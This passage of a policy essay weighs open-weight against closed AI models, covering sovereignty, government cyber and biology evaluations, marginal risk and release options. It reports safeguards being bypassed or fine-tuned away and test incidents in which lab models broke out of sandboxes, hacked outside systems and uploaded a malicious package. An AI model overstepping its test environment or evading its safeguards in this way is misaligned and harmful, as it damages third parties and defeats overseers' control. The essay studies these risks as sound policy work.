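American policy is less consistent. In June 2026 the government treated use of a hosted Claude model as an export, which is almost the opposite of what China proposed in October. It also reportedly left open models out of its security review. Its strictest action therefore applied to closed models, perhaps because an order to the laboratory that controls them works immediately. The administration wants American open models to spread abroad, so it accepts some loss of control in return for influence.

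A government's preference can also reverse when the model comes from a rival country. Washington has less to fear from Qwen on an American company's servers than on Alibaba's, where Alibaba can read the queries and shut off access. A government would find it most convenient if its own companies sold access abroad while foreign companies published their weights, but two rival governments can't both have that.

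### Can open weights make other countries independent?

Countries without a frontier laboratory have strong reasons to want weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects to build domestic computing capacity, models or datasets in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues for owning a model instead of renting access, and notes that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' API use. He works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the risk he describes is real. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, and their governments had no say in the decision.

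Sharma accepts that a downloaded model gives a country control that telecom equipment doesn't, because the country can copy the file and keep it forever. But she writes that countries using Chinese models still become dependent because of "the next release they don't have".

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how fast a country would fall behind if Beijing stopped new open-model releases. In early 2026, Epoch equated a four-month lag with 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. After a year without a new open model, a country would be about 24 points further behind the frontier, three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That would hurt a cybersecurity agency much more than a tax office that uses its model to sort letters. Even the agency would have months to respond, whereas an API customer can lose access to its model in a day.

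A country can also lose control over the machines that run the model. The sovereign AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, according to Sharma. She also argues that China uses free models to attract customers to its clouds, chips and training programmes, much as it once used cheap loans to sell telecom networks.

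Her main example is Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit to build a network with ZTE equipment. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the country lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. The United States found its own dependence on Chinese equipment expensive to undo. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

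For now, models are much easier to replace than telecom networks. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is still "a shopper". Switching will get harder if the ministry's engineers learn only Chinese tools and it builds years of adaptations on one family of models. Southeast Asia's main regional projects have reduced this risk by using both American and Chinese base models. Brookings (2026) recommends a similar approach, "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies whom it depends on for chips, data and models, finds several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch.

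This works only if there is a second good supplier. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. But in November, Mistral's model and the best American open model were both far behind K3.1 Pro. Just Security argues against U.S. limits on open releases because they would leave other countries with fewer alternatives to Chinese models. China's draft strengthens that argument, because a country that relies on Chinese weights may soon need another source for its next model.

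## What is lost when no one can monitor or withdraw a model?

A government ministry or a criminal gang that downloads an open-weight model can keep it, whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. The strongest argument for central control is that once a developer has published the weights, it cannot ban the gang, strengthen the safeguards or switch the model off. How much the public loses depends on what the model can do, what attackers could do without it, and how well closed laboratories use the control they have.

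### A decision nobody can reverse

The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, and people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's trained refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for something harmless can also weaken those refusals by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

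A laboratory can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't take them back once they are public. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model, open or closed, has a dangerous ability its developer missed. If the model is closed, the public is exposed until the developer notices and blocks the ability, which might take a month. If the weights are public, the exposure lasts until defences catch up, which might take two years, or 24 times as long.

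This argument applies even to careful developers who are usually right. It also applies to models that aren't dangerous at release, because people keep finding better ways to fine-tune models and connect them to other software. But it has little force for a model that couldn't do much harm whoever used it, so supporters of central control also need evidence about what open models can do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

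Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

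The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the models might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

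Testing an altered copy was a good choice, because a serious attacker would alter the model too. Few attackers would have training tools as good as OpenAI's, so the experiment probably came close to the worst case at the time. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it measured test scores, which don't show what a person could achieve in a real laboratory. The reassuring result also isn't evidence that the much stronger open models of 2026 are safe.

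### Government tests of Chinese models

In a July 2026 assessment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. It was about as skilled as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and people who hosted it themselves could get around its safeguards.

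AISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. In addition to testing narrow skills, AISI has models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the testing.

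The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Fully exploiting one of these flaws lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 fully exploited none of them, while the most capable models fully exploited 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

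K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no defenders and its designers deliberately left a path through it.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare skill, but it makes K3 look less useful to criminals than it is. Anyone can download K3, while a criminal with an ordinary account can't use a closed model with its safeguards off.

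### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and ranked third, behind those two, at exploiting them. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence after two weeks of testing with selected partners.

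The model has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it fits on one large accelerator, while K3 needs eight. Many more people can therefore run it.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders in April. Both models can build a complete, working exploit without help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

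Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the training is the only one of these protections that remains.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was partly evaluating its own safeguards. Its results don't mean that Claude is safe from skilled attackers, since the GTG-1002 group had deceived Claude a year earlier. However, other testers' findings support much of what Anthropic said about GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular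 had recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The testers agree less about how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses GLM-5.3 to estimate the cybersecurity gap for Epoch AI, and the result is larger than Z.ai's own scores suggest. Irregular found that memorized code can inflate such scores. When its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source code, GLM-5.3's recall of the original contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorized, but it can't do that with a company's private code. Irregular had seen the same effect in closed models, so this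 effect casts doubt on absolute scores more than on comparisons between models.

There is therefore strong evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but the claim that it matches Mythos Preview depends more on which test one trusts.

### How much harm does one release add?

Even a capable model with weak safeguards might not make the world much more dangerous. Marginal risk is the harm an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools. Suppose attackers would carry out 100 serious break-ins in a year without a new model and 110 with it. The marginal risk is ten break-ins, even if the attackers use the new model for all 110. If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, the release adds only about three.

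Attackers had plenty of alternatives before GLM-5.3. They could already download GLM-5.2 and K3, and GTG-1002 had managed to use Claude. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models. But K3 never took full control of a target in the governments' test, while GLM-5.3 reportedly built working exploits in about one attempt in eight. The tests may have differed, but this looks like a real step forward for open models.

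The added risk also depends on who is attacking. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that a state with hundreds of hacking experts would gain far less from the better model. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3 most helps attackers with little skill, who are also the people a closed model's safeguards are most likely to stop.

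States may gain secrecy instead, since no laboratory would have records of what a group like GTG-1002 did with GLM-5.3 if the group ran it on its own machines. States can also train an open model further. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, discussed with ChinaTalk how states could turn models like GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons".

There is little sign of harm so far. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert, who in April had called the fear of a future open-weight Mythos "misguided" in *Interconnects*, thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model, if any,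 an attacker used.

Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical security flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Disclosures alone don't answer it, because each one shows only that somebody found and reported a flaw. A count of attacks would be more useful, especially if investigators could tell how often attackers had relied on an open model.

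Marginal risk can also mislead developers who use it to decide on releases. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether the model did much better than existing open models. If ten developers in a row each release a model 5% more dangerous than the last, each can say it added little, but the tenth model is about 63% more dangerous than the one they started from. A fixed limit on ability would prevent this, but it might also stop a developer from releasing a model no more dangerous than one already free to download.

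### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Supporters of open release often argue that defenders benefit more than attackers, and in cybersecurity they have a reasonable case. Software companies can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it and send fixes to every customer. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI had so far favoured defenders. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were still poor.

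Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview months before attackers had anything similar, so Glasswing is weaker support for open release than it looks. It shows that defenders can do a lot with a head start, which open release removes. A fix also protects only the people who install it. A hospital with old equipment and one overworked technician may take months to update, while an attacker with GLM-5.3 can start at once.

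Closed models have also been unhelpful to defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July break-in. Anthropic says it expects to block Fable 5 from high-risk security work, including break-ins that companies pay for to test their own defences, until it can better identify legitimate users. A small security firm without access to Mythos may therefore get more help from an open model. Wide access probably helps organisations with skilled staff who can install fixes quickly, and hurts those without them.

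Some security experts think the choice is disappearing anyway. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities away from malicious users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants policymakers to stop focusing on denying attackers access. If they are right, spending money on updating old systems would do more good than arguing over the next release, although delaying a release would still give people more time to update.

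In biology, the argument that wide access helps defenders is much weaker because, as Amodei said in July, a defence could take years. Defenders would be far behind even if they learned the same things from a model on the same day as attackers. Open models can help biologists with useful research, but the benefit would come too late to stop an attack.

The evidence that open models are dangerous is also thinner in biology. A model can give advice, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss couldn't show whether an amateur with the altered model would succeed, and CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 concerns which questions the model blocks, not how much its answers help. The case for caution rests mostly on how much harm an epidemic could do, since it could kill even people who never use the technology. A small added chance of one could therefore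 outweigh large everyday benefits.

### When closed laboratories' own models broke into outside systems

Central control protects the public only if the company in control notices problems in time. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. One was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have been running it. OpenAI had all the powers that supporters of central control want a developer to have, but it didn't stop the models before they reached another company's systems.

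SiliconANGLE's 20 July headline, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), did not identify the attacker. By 28 July, OpenAI had admitted that the attacker was its own models. Wei (2026) notes this admission in arguing that closed models aren't inherently safer, in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. Claude then broke into outside systems, and in one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt to hide their actions. The Muse Spark 1.1 incident that MacCarthy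 cited also happened during a test.

In these incidents, Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards it puts on released versions, which is normal in tests of hacking ability. A barrier between the test and the internet was supposed to prevent harm, but it failed, and the filters that stop customers from hacking were not in place. The incidents therefore show that keeping the weights private can't prevent harm by itself, though they don't show that the protections on released models fail.

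Control was more useful after the incidents. The laboratories had transcripts, so they could work out what their models had done and correct the tests. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which might reveal other incidents, and question employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Nobody could investigate this way after an anonymous attacker used a downloaded model, unless the police seized the machine. But outsiders learn about incidents at a closed laboratory largely because the laboratory chooses to report them.

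Publishing the weights wouldn't have prevented any of these break-ins. Open-weight developers run risky tests of their own, including the one K3 escaped from. The incidents are a reason to want outside inspection of every laboratory that builds such models, whether or not it publishes the weights.

### Options between private and public weights

Several proposals would let a developer keep some control for a while, or reduce the harm if it gives control up.

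| Proposal | What the developer controls | How long the control lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Release tiers tied to testing | Who gets the model and in what form | Until the tests justify publishing the weights |
| Delayed release | Access for everyone | Until the release date |
| Early access for defenders | Who may use the model first | Until the weights or a rival's equivalent are public |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | What the model knows at release | It ends at release, though others must then work to add the knowledge back |

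Özcan and colleagues argue for tiers because developers have no common standard. One company can publish a model after minimal testing even if another has judged a similar one too dangerous to publish. The work on gpt-oss and K3 shows that useful tests are possible before release, including tests of a deliberately altered copy, but not what score should count as safe. A tier system also needs someone with the power to block a release, and the British and American testers had no power over Moonshot.

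Delays are easier to arrange. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for a delay. Two weeks is enough time for partners to find some flaws, but not for most of the world to install the fixes. Anyone could already download the model when CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it couldn't control how people used the weights once they were public.

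Defenders would benefit from a longer delay. AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models as preparation time. A developer that wanted to preserve that time would have to wait months to publish a model near the frontier and would lose customers and attention to any rival that didn't wait.

Early access has the best record of these proposals, because the Glasswing partners used it to find thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. A developer can offer it and still publish the weights later, as Z.ai did on a smaller scale. But some of those flaws may not have been fixed, and other tools might have found many of them. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its system was beating Mythos in several tests. The developer also chooses which defenders get early access, so the organisations that most need help may have to wait.

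Training a model without dangerous knowledge is the only one of the four that still offers protection after release. Ordinary safety training leaves that knowledge in the model and teaches it to withhold it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies of how fine-tuning weakens this training. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. Long attempts to train the models on the subject afterward failed, and they performed about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool might get around this protection.

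This approach suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out a narrow set of papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that can find and fix bugs already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Removing that knowledge would make it worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws.
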